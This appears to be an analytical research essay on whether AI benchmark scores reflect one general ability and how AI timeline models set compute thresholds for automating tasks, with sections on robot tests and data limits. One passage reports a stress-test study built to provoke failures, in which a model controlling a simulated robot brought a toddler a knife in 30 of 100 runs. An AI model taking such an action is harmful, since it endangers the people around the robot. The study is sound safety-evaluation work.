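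The usual measure of variation is variance, the square of the standard deviation. Each adjusted test has a variance of 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3. The general scores have a variance of about 2.35, which is 78 per cent of that total. The other 22 per cent is variation that one number per model cannot reproduce, such as model B beating model C at coding. Statisticians call this method principal component analysis, and they call the weighted sum the first component.

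### One dimension behind dozens of tests

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to real results, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar across benchmarks, including those for science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, so the pattern is about as strong in AI models.

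Models that rank high on one test tend to rank high on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this regularity into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on a single formula:

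expected score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the formula lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It explains an average of 71 per cent of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40.

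Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) had earlier linked such scores to compute in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. An ordinary scaling law covers one family of models at a time, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. The paper extracted a few ability scores from benchmark results and allowed each family its own efficiency in producing them, which made it possible to fit many families together. This is close to what a single-threshold model assumes, with effective compute as the common measure.

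Nobody has established that AI abilities vary along a single dimension. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and say that real abilities are more varied. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one research team found three factors in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) notes that the result also depends on which AI systems an analyst includes, and that the population of systems keeps changing.

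Epoch AI's second component is only borderline significant. It separates models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from those good at vision and mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised it as a description of Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has concentrated on coding agents, so the pattern probably reflects a commercial choice.

That choice bears on why the general factor exists. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers work on them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claude's uneven profile is weak evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat stronger evidence,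 although that training might generalise well.

The difference matters for forecasting because an ability that nobody has worked on should still improve in a deep world, but could stay where it is for years in a contingent one, even as the index rises.

### One scale can hold many thresholds

Even if a single general factor explained all the differences between models' scores, AI could still reach human level on different tasks at different amounts of compute. Those thresholds depend on how tasks differ in difficulty, and factor analysis removes these differences by subtracting each test's average score.

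Suppose the four invented models also took a laundry test and scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent. After the adjustment, their laundry scores would be identical to their mathematics scores, so the two tests would correlate perfectly, even though the best model would get 80 per cent in mathematics and 8 per cent in laundry.

The formula behind the Epoch index does keep this information, in its difficulty term, and differences in difficulty can represent a great deal of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models that

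capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + a constant for the quality of the algorithms

Getting the same score on a benchmark that is one unit more difficult therefore takes e^(1/0.168), or about 380, times as much compute with the same algorithms. One unit is slightly less than the difference in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The multiple is very uncertain, since the three Llama families imply values from about 150 to 4,200, but even a 150-fold difference is too large for both benchmarks to share a single compute threshold.

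In Moravec's picture of a flooded landscape, a general factor would mean that one water level describes each model, though some tasks could still be on higher ground than others.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the size of a step depends on modelling assumptions, so ten points at one end need not equal ten at the other. A difference between two tasks is easier to interpret in hours of work or years of delay.

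### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses such a unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the trade-off between this measure and the Epoch index, which can combine many more benchmarks because its points don't have to correspond to anything outside the tests.

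Where the two measures overlap in Ho and colleagues' data, capability scores explain 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks. Results in other fields are less consistent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's driver-assistance system.

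| Field | Time horizon, early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, mathematics contests | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

A fiftyfold difference is 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, computer use would be almost two years behind software, which matches METR's own estimate. The lag stays constant as long as the two fields improve at the same rate.

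Driving is different because it improved more slowly. A tenfold gain takes about 13 months when performance doubles every four months, but five and a half years when it doubles every 20. Two abilities can therefore both improve every year while the slower one reaches each new threshold further behind the faster one.

These figures are from early 2025, and METR warns that any one of them could be far from the true value. The paper introducing OSWorld, the main test of computer use, attributes 75 per cent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If clicking was the real obstacle, one modest improvement could remove most of the lag in computer use, though models did about as badly on a browser test that did not depend on images. The length of a video hardly affected how difficult questions about it were, so a time horizon meant little for that task.

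Time horizons probably vary more across tasks than METR measured. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Management and nursing are two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States, but benchmarks mostly omit the skills they require. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls AI capabilities "jagged" and predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude. For example, Epoch AI reports that models could already find facts quickly in texts that would take most people days to read when they were still failing more than half of OSWorld's tasks, which take people about two minutes.

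### Profiles with gaps

Some researchers now describe AI the way psychologists describe people, with a profile of abilities as well as an overall score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper adapts tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 per cent.

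The score covers ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, each worth a tenth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights can hide a missing ability. A model that was perfect in nine areas but could not store new memories would score 90 per cent. Reynolds notes that many models of the time did score zero on memory storage and relied instead on very long inputs or searching external records.

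*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the resulting profile as strong in areas that depend on knowledge but critically deficient in basic machinery such as long-term memory. The definition requires parity across the whole profile, so the systems tested in 2025 fail it, however high their best scores.

This is better evidence of separate thresholds than a low correlation would be. An assistant that forgets everything between conversations can pass a law exam but will struggle to run a client's case for six months. External records may substitute well enough for memory in many jobs, so an AI that scores zero on a memory test designed for people might still automate them. But more compute spent on the same kind of training would not obviously give a model a lasting memory, so the threshold for memory is hard to express in FLOP.

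### Growing at the same time

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words. This is because older children have bigger feet and know more words, and the correlation nearly disappears among children of the same age. Collections of AI scores also mix models of different ages, so correlations between scores on different tasks may not come from a common underlying ability.

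For example, suppose the odds of success at two tasks both double every year. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Models reach a 50 per cent chance of success at the first task in 2022 and at the second in 2032.

| Year | Success at the first task | Success at the second task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 94% | 1.5% |
| 2028 | 98% | 6% |
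| 2032 | 99.9% | 50% |

Each new model beats the one before at both tasks, so the rank correlation is 1, although the thresholds are ten years apart.

Real progress is less smooth. Suppose that each model is typically about a year ahead of or behind the trend at each task, and that being ahead at one says nothing about being ahead at the other. If developers release models evenly over T years, the variance of the release dates is T²/12, and the correlation between the two underlying abilities is

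correlation = (T²/12) ÷ (T²/12 + 1)

| Period covered by the models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 |
| 2 years | 0.25 |
| 6 years | 0.75 |
| 10 years | 0.89 |

The formula doesn't include the ten-year gap between the thresholds, so a thirty-year gap would give the same figures. With six years of models, the correlation is about the same as Epoch AI's median of 0.73, even though the two abilities in this example have only time in common. Time may not explain all of the real correlations, but correlations of that size would appear even if time were the only cause. Epoch AI acknowledges that "models separated by years differ on almost any task" and that benchmarks covering long periods will show higher correlations.

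The shared trend is a reasonable argument for using effective compute as an input, but it doesn't support the assumption that the same amount is enough for every task. A defender of single-threshold models could argue that if compute drives both abilities, they should rise together, and tracking compute is the right way to forecast both.

Another problem is that the tests don't cover physical tasks, such as moving an object. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks behind the Epoch index cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

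Language models also learn from much the same public text. If that text contains plenty of chemistry, law and programming, a bigger model will improve at all three, so the three abilities will correlate. The correlation therefore reflects the contents of the web as well as intelligence, and it may not extend to abilities that people rarely write down.

### A humanoid robot as a test outside text

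Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

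GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success varied much more between tasks than between these models. Astra always succeeded at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt without disturbing a package. But the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

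Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus, conveyor and walking tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks, which include moving a chess piece, putting a box on a shelf and watering plants. Hardly any of the individual tasks therefore has a success rate near its average of about 60 per cent.

Astra was well ahead on the robot, even though Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Fable 5.2 on its general Intelligence Index that month, so the order of the models does not simply follow general ability. Astra's lead of 18 successes in 100 is unlikely to be luck, although the difference between Fable 5.2 and Sol easily could be.

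General ability appears to matter more in a larger comparison. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. Across 21 language models, this rating has a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on coding tests. Some correlation is expected, because these models control robots by writing code and the list again mixes older and newer models. Still, a model's general ability provides a good first estimate of how well it will do with a robot.

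The newest leaders don't fit that pattern. On Playground's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. After allowing for both coding and general intelligence, Astra rates 362 points above the trend set by earlier models, or about eight times the expected odds, and Fable 5.2 rates 186 points above, or about three times. Gemini 4 Carbon is close to the trend. Its coding score rose 20 percentile points over its predecessor's, far more than Astra's rose over GPT-6 Astra's. But its robot rating rose only 70 points, compared with 317 for Astra.

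Playground believes that some developers now train their models specifically for robots, though it says public results cannot confirm this. (The company sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.) If Playground is right, this fits the contingent world, where developers have to work on robot skill separately. Such work can produce quick gains. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but over the next three months the leading model's odds rose 21-fold.

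An earlier contest suggests that language models' ability to follow instructions and judge space carries over to robots better than their ability to handle objects. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated comparison of four language models with programs built specially for robots. The language models were far better at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to a specialised program, Paimon, at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both hands once instructed to use the handles.

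Good judgement in text doesn't reliably carry over to controlling a robot either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as scenes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so this rate is not a good estimate for real homes. But a text benchmark would have missed these failures, even though the models and situations were the same.

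### What a simulation leaves out

Simulations seem to be fairly good at ranking robot programs. NVIDIA reports that programs' rankings on its simulated benchmark correlate strongly with their rankings on RoboArena, which uses real robots. However, the programs it lists are mostly specialised robot models, and a simulation that ranks programs correctly may still get their success rates wrong.

Success rates on real robots can be much lower. Playground reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model usage. The humanoid test used different tasks, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much performance drops from simulation to reality. But a 61 per cent average in one setting is a poor guide to success in another. Simulated gripping also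 only approximates real gripping.

Scores also depend heavily on how much of the robot a model has to control. In Anthropic's tests, models did much better when they supervised an already trained controller than when they controlled the joints directly. A score credited to a language model may therefore reflect both its general reasoning and another system's movement skills, and the two need not have the same compute threshold.

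The laundry task is the hardest to use for forecasting. Every model ended with an empty drum, so the final counts are all zero and can't correlate with anything. Adding them to a principal component analysis wouldn't change the strength of the general factor. They also provide no trend to extrapolate. The threshold is above all the models tested, but the counts would be the same whether the next release could do the job or it took another ten years.

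## How do timeline models represent many thresholds instead of one?

A forecaster who accepts that tasks have different thresholds still has to estimate them. For a task that every AI system fails, such as doing the laundry in the humanoid test, there is no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters therefore assume that the thresholds follow a distribution. They estimate one or two points on a curve that runs from the easiest tasks to the hardest, then use a formula to fill in the rest. The choice of formula can matter as much as the estimates. In almost every timeline model so far, the thresholds are defined by compute alone.

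### Two numbers for all cognitive tasks

Davidson's 2023 model builds on Cotra's but replaces her single requirement with a range set by two numbers. The first is the effective compute needed to train AI for all cognitive tasks, which Davidson put at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The second is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute this takes than training AI for the easiest 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. Davidson's best guess for the gap was 10^4, so training AI for the easiest 20 per cent would take 10^32 FLOP.

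The model's code works out every other threshold from these two numbers. It takes the seventh root of the gap as a unit,

unit = gap^(1/7)

and divides the top requirement by larger and larger powers of that unit. With a gap of 10^4, the unit is about 3.7.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Formula | FLOP needed (top 10^36, gap 10^4) | FLOP needed (top 10^39, gap 10^7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10^36 | 10^39 |
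| 50% | top ÷ unit^4 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | top ÷ unit^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | top ÷ unit^8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | top ÷ unit^9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 0% (automation begins) | top ÷ unit^10.5 | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

The model joins these points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so every percentage has its own threshold. AI takes over a task once someone has completed a large enough training run and there is enough compute to run the trained AI. The model has a similar set of thresholds for the compute needed to run it. The people who did that task then move to work that AI cannot do.

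If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would take about seven years to grow by the four orders of magnitude between AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and AI that can do all of them. In Davidson's model this takes about three and a half years, because investors notice AI's value and start spending far more once it can do 6 per cent of tasks, and because AI systems do a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms.

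Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for a gap of 10^4 was thin. Comparisons between animals suggest a smaller gap. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has at most about twice as long to learn, so a small increase in "training" separates an animal that can do almost no office work from one that can do all of it. But this comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, which ignores the possibility that AI is far better suited to some tasks than to others.

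Extrapolated results for language models suggested a larger gap: AI could master some benchmarks with about 10^4 times less training compute than others. Davidson expected tasks across the economy to vary more than benchmarks do, which would make 10^4 a low estimate.

### When hard tasks get harder, easy ones get easier

Critics who read the code found an odd consequence of the formula. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest cognitive tasks need a great deal of training by trial and error. Such training can take a lot of compute. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but took about 20,000 times as much compute to train. The forecaster therefore raises the top requirement from 10^36 to 10^39. The evidence about the easiest fifth of tasks has not changed, so the forecaster keeps the threshold for those tasks at 10^32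 by raising the gap to 10^7.

In the last column of the table, the threshold for 5 per cent of tasks falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, a twelfth of what it was, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. The surge of investment then arrives about two and a half years sooner.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

5 per cent threshold = 20 per cent threshold ÷ gap^(2.5/7)

If the 20 per cent threshold is fixed, a larger gap lowers the 5 per cent threshold. The formula uses the gap to measure how spread out all tasks are, so a wider spread above the 20 per cent mark also means a wider spread below it.

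Davidson defends the formula by arguing that if tasks bunch together above 20 per cent, they probably bunch together below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it shouldn't be compulsory. The formula also conflicts with Davidson's own view of the easy tasks. He expected the distance from 1 to 20 per cent to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20 to 100, but the code makes the first distance just under two orders of magnitude and the second four.

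The critics' repair ties the easy thresholds to the 20 per cent threshold alone. Tasks at the 10 per cent mark need 0.139 times as much compute as those at 20 per cent, tasks at 5 per cent need 0.037 times as much, and automation begins at 0.01 times. The 50 per cent threshold becomes a weighted average:

50 per cent threshold = 0.00508 × top + 0.99492 × 20 per cent threshold

These constants reproduce Davidson's original thresholds when the top is 10^36 and the gap is 10^4. If the top rises to 10^39, the thresholds at and below 20 per cent don't change, and the time from 20 to 100 per cent is 11 years, compared with 8.6 in the unrepaired model.

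The critics' formula has its own flaw, in the middle of the distribution. The top requirement is thousands of times larger than the 20 per cent threshold, so it dominates the average even with a weight of half a per cent. Raising the top a thousandfold therefore raises the 50 per cent threshold almost a thousandfold, to 10^36.7, whereas Davidson's formula raises it only about 19-fold. A forecaster who learns something about the very hardest tasks must then accept a drastic change for average ones. The critics offered their formula only to expose the assumption, which it does well. Any formula that derives a whole distribution from two numbers will force changes that the evidence does not support.

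The critics also object to changing one input at a time. Whatever makes the hard tasks slow to automate might also make it harder for AI to substitute for people in research, which is a separate input in the model. So widening the gap without changing anything else may produce an impossible scenario.

A more basic limit is that Davidson's percentages cover only cognitive tasks, so AI could reach 100 per cent in this model without being able to do physical work such as unblocking a drain. The model can represent uneven progress through office work, but not the reversal in which language arrives before robotics. It also cannot represent a shortage of data. Suppose that AI automates the easy tasks, progress on the rest stalls for lack of good examples, and disappointed investors withdraw. Full automation might then take decades even if it required quite little compute.

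### A straight line from compute to automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) sets out a model that links AI development to the whole economy, and it uses a simpler distribution. It needs a starting level of effective compute, S, a level for full automation, T, and the share of tasks that machines can already do. Between the two levels, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, C:

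share automated = initial share + (1 − initial share) × (log C − log S) ÷ (log T − log S)

The default initial share is 10 per cent, and the default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP, which Epoch AI took from Cotra's work. The starting level depends on a "gap fraction". This is the distance from S to T, in orders of magnitude, divided by the distance to T from the largest training run at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI put at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That run was 10.8 orders of magnitude short of T. With a gap fraction of 0.55, automation resumes at about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each further tenfold increase in compute automates another 15 per cent of tasks. (Epoch AI gives the fraction as 0.52 in one place, which would roughly double the starting level.)

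This design reverses the awkward result in Davidson's model. If the requirement for full automation rises a thousandfold and the gap fraction stays at 0.55, the starting level rises about 22-fold. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks therefore makes the easiest ones harder in one model and easier in the other, in both cases without any evidence about easy tasks.

The borrowed requirement may also be too high. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, a requirement of 10^36.5 in 2020 terms would be about 10^34.1 in 2025 terms.

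Epoch AI's model improves on a fixed threshold in one respect, because it lets extra running compute make up for too little training. By default, using 100 times more compute to run a system is worth 10 times more training compute, and developers can raise running compute by up to 100,000 times. A system can therefore do tasks that call for about 300 times the training compute it received, but the hardest of these need the full increase in running compute. This captures the gains developers have made since 2024 by letting models reason for longer.

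The minimum compute needed to run AI also varies a billionfold across tasks. For the easiest tasks, Epoch AI based the minimum on a 1990s program that recognised handwritten digits, and for the hardest, on an estimate of the brain's computing power, raised by one or two orders of magnitude. The model therefore uses Moravec's comparison with the brain only for the hardest tasks.

Epoch AI's model has no input for data. *GATE* warns that this could make its dates too early, especially for physical tasks, where data are expensive to gather. The model also doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work. Unlike Davidson's 100 per cent, Epoch AI's covers all tasks in the economy, so in the model folding laundry and drafting contracts differ only in how much compute they need.

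Epoch AI considered separating manual from cognitive work but judged this "highly speculative", because nobody has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or how robots would perform them. That is a fair reason, but leaving the distinction out is speculative too. In this model, as in Moravec's flooded landscape, tasks are automated in a fixed order, and economic incentives can affect only how soon each one is automated.

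### Does the list of tasks have an end?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) also ranks tasks by the compute they require, but focuses mainly on whether human work has a most difficult task. If it does, growing compute will eventually automate every task. If there are always more complex tasks, the automated share can keep approaching 100 per cent without ever reaching it.

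The tasks in Korinek and Suh's model are much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are confused. Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations only recombine such tasks. A prompt engineer decides what output is wanted, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again, and people did all of those things before generative AI existed.

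This addresses a problem in Davidson's model, whose list of tasks stops in 2022. Davidson suggested that anyone who expects new kinds of work should raise the top requirement to include them. But the kinds of work that will exist when AI matches people depend on when that happens, so the forecaster would need to know the date before calculating it.

Korinek and Suh assume that the most complex task machines can do, I, grows exponentially. With no upper limit on complexity, they use a distribution with an infinite tail:

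share not automated = I^(−λ)

A larger λ means a thinner tail. Under this rule, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With an upper limit, I_max, the main scenarios use

share automated = log I ÷ log I_max

which is a straight line like Epoch AI's. Korinek and Suh chose the limit so that full automation arrives after 20 years in one scenario and after 5 in another, matching a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

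Early progress says very little about which rule is true. Suppose machines automate 5 per cent of tasks in the first year under either rule. (The figure is invented.)

| Year | Share automated, no upper limit | Share automated, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |

After five years, a scenario with a thick tail of difficult tasks and one with an upper limit on difficulty differ by too little to measure, but they lead to opposite results for workers. Production needs all the tasks, so while some still require people, labour can stay scarce and wages can keep rising with output. Wages keep rising indefinitely if the tail is thick enough, but if there is an upper limit, they collapse as the economy approaches it.

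Wages can also collapse earlier. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. Korinek's later summary of the scenarios, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), notes that fast automation can lower wages even if full automation never comes.

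The scenario closest to the reversal mixes the two distributions. AI quickly automates a large block of tasks, such as those in cognitive jobs, but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because so many people compete for the remaining work. They recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

The argument for an upper limit is that the human brain has finite computing power, so no human task can require an infinite amount. This holds for the compute needed to run a task, which is how Korinek and Suh define complexity, but it doesn't limit the training or data needed to find the right program. The paper blurs this distinction by citing growth in training compute as part of its evidence that machines will handle increasingly complex tasks.

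One of its examples has also aged badly. Korinek and Suh cite walking on two legs over uneven ground as a task that takes a lot of computation. Robots now walk well using small models trained in simulation, which suggests that the main obstacle was a lack of practice data. A ranking by compute would have put walking in the wrong place. (Their basic model covers cognitive tasks, and an extension treats physical ones separately.)

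### A threshold taken from coding tests

The forecasts described so far take their top requirement from the brain or assume one. For its December 2025 AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, instead extrapolated from AI performance to date, using METR's time horizons for software tasks.

The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, the forecasters estimated how the time horizon grows with effective compute, guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculated the effective compute at which AI would reach it. They then used a simulation to estimate when that would happen, accounting for growth in computing power and research staff and for AI's help with research.

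The model measures coding skill and "research taste", which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, on separate scales. An AI may therefore be able to do all of a company's coding before it can direct the research. The model thus has more than one threshold, though both skills rise with the same effective compute. The forecasters derive general abilities from research abilities by what they called a very rough translation.

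The guess about the required horizon has a large effect on the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One change was to cut the required horizon from three years of human work to one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

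The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, so if horizons double every four months, the uncertainty about where AI stands today equals more than a year of progress.

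Even within software, a single horizon covers very different tasks, so the threshold for coding depends on the kind of task and the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years or even decades, where the results are easy to check and few new ideas are needed. For 90 per cent reliability on the same kind of task, the forecast was more like hours or days.

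In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to set the requirement, company revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version extrapolates the amount above 1:

months to wait = doubling time × log2((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. On those estimates, reaching 20 would take 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study it considered biased downwards, it would take about 33 months.

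The full model contains a distribution of thresholds for coding tasks. The AI Futures Project explains that three things determine it: the present speed-up, the level of capability at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and a shape parameter that controls whether coding tasks have a long tail of difficult cases or become automatable nearly all at once. In the versions based on time horizons and revenue, the forecasters get the capability level by extrapolating the trend. In the uplift version, they specify how fast the speed-up is growing and derive the level from the model. This improves on Davidson's formula because forecasters can now use observations of AI at work to help estimate how far away the hardest tasks are, but only for coding, where AI already does a large part of the work.

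All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views. Their median dates for an Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Eli Lifland).

### Adjusting for data by hand

The AI Futures Model has no separate input for data either, and implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland thinks this probably makes the dates a little too early, so he corrects for it outside the model. In December 2025 he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes. He made the same kind of adjustment in August. Because he combined the two reasons, we can't tell how many months he added for data.

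A small correction is defensible for coding because developers can generate programming problems and check the answers automatically, so compute can produce much of the data. The same correction would be far too small for a robot that needs thousands of times more recordings than anyone has. The AI Futures Project also writes that treating training compute, its own main variable, as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

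The latest update found a large error in the opposite direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

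All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. With AI at roughly this level, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They could not establish why the model had been wrong.

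So the most detailed of these models underestimated the pace of progress in the work it represents best. That is a reason to distrust precise dates from any of them, but data limits could still matter. AI research is mostly screen work with plentiful data, so it can progress faster than predicted even if tasks that need something else are delayed for a long time.

### A toy model with two requirements

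A small example shows what changes when a task needs data as well as compute. All of its numbers are invented. The largest training run starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows tenfold a year. The largest collection of robot data starts at 10^5 hours and triples every year. AI can do a task once it has enough of both:

arrival = the later of the compute date and the data date

compute date = log10(FLOP needed ÷ 10^27)

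data date = log10(hours needed ÷ 10^5) ÷ log10(3)

| Task | Compute needed (FLOP) | Robot data needed (hours) | Compute date | Data date | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a contract | 10^28 | None | Year 1 | – | Year 1 |
| Running a software project | 10^30 | None | Year 3 | – | Year 3 |
| Folding mixed laundry | 10^28 | 10^8 | Year 1 | Year 6.3 | Year 6.3 |

Laundry needs no more compute than the contract and a hundred times less than the software project. But it arrives last, more than five years after there is enough compute to train a laundry robot.

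Compute and data now have separate effects. If compute grows a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, the contract arrives after six months and the software project after a year and a half, but laundry still arrives at year 6.3. If data growth speeds up to tenfold a year from year 3, perhaps because companies start recording thousands of people at work, laundry arrives at year 4.6 and the other two dates stay the same. Progress on computer tasks is therefore a poor guide to when laundry will arrive, and a jump in data could bring robots sooner than past progress suggests.

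A model that tracks only compute could still fit these events perfectly. The largest training run reaches about 10^33.3 FLOP by year 6.3, when laundry arrives, so the model would set laundry's threshold there, at nearly 200,000 times the real requirement. The mistake would show up only if conditions changed. If compute grew a hundredfold a year from the start, for example, the model would predict laundry in year 3.1, but laundry would still arrive in year 6.3. A compute threshold inferred from an arrival date may therefore reflect how fast some other input grew.

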